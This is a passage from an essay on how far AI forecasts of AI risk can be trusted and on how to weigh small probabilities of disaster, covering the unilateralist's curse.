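According to Metaculus, typical questions in the spring contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. All resolved within months, so the record is much weaker evidence of whether AI can forecast the effects of AGI over decades. Sempere (2023) had raised the same objection to human superforecasters in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*.

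AI forecasters also struggle with conditional questions, such as how the risk of war would change if governments banned the largest training runs. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). History can't be rerun, so the institute is now using a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. AI forecasters, like people, also tend to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

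That shared error is a reason not to count an AI's agreement with human experts as independent support. The models learned from text that people wrote, including their forecasts, and they search the same news. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard the institute launched in September 2026, on which a group of AI models estimates the chance of various catastrophes. It updates weekly and includes estimates of how the risks would change if AI progressed faster or slower. The dashboard makes it easy to see whether news has moved the estimates, but nobody knows yet whether they are accurate.

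It is better to decide how much an AI's forecast should count before asking for it, because afterward it is tempting to accept the forecast only if it agrees with your own. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centers, which his political allies were working toward. They put the chance of one at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was outside what they are good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look". He may well be right about the question, but he discounted the forecasts after seeing them.

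The number may also be the least useful part of a forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change that. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but had written a year earlier that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. A reader who doubts a researcher's prediction can ask an AI system for the strongest case against it and the most similar past events, then check both directly.

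### Acting on a 5% chance

How likely a disaster is and what to do about it are separate questions. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger observes that debates about AI policy usually assume the risks are big enough to matter, but that the participants rarely state the probability they start from. The basic calculation is simple:

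Value of a precaution = reduction in probability × size of the loss

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, and a precaution would cut the chance to 4%. The precaution is worth $100 billion, so a government should buy it if it costs $5 billion. Its supporters don't have to claim the disaster is certain. Homeowners reason the same way when they insure against a fire that will probably never happen.

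Exaggerating the risk still does harm, because it makes the precaution seem worth more than it is. If the disaster were certain, cutting its chance by the same fifth, to 80%, would be worth $2 trillion. Someone who believes de Garis's "almost certain" could justify sacrifices that make no sense if the chance is 5%, let alone 0.5%.

Critics object that this reasoning can justify almost anything. If avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 trillion is worth $10 million, then so is avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a thousand times as much, and anyone can invent a bigger loss. In the extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. The objection is serious when someone has more or less made up the probability, but it is much weaker when the probability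 is 5%, the chance of rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die.

Precautions also have risks. If a strict ban on advanced AI lowered the chance of one disaster from 5% to 4%, but enforcing it raised the chance of an equally bad war by one percentage point, the ban would not make people safer overall. People who use small probabilities to argue for a policy also have to count the small probabilities that the policy will cause harm.

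When a probability is mostly a guess, it may help to use a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains this with a partly hidden die. One side has a star, two don't, and the other three are hidden, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. Similarly, a government might put the chance of an AI disaster somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. It should take precautions that are worth the cost even at 0.1%. For those that are worth it only near 10%, it could first spend money on narrowing the range, unless waiting would make the precaution impossible.

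A drastic step by one actor needs even more caution. Imagine that bombing a rival's data center would do more harm than good, but that ten governments each have a 16% chance of concluding the opposite. If their errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one government makes this mistake, and it can carry out the attack alone. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, and it means that a government that alone favors an attack should suspect its own estimate. The curse matters much less for steps that a government can easily reverse, such as a temporary requirement to test new models.
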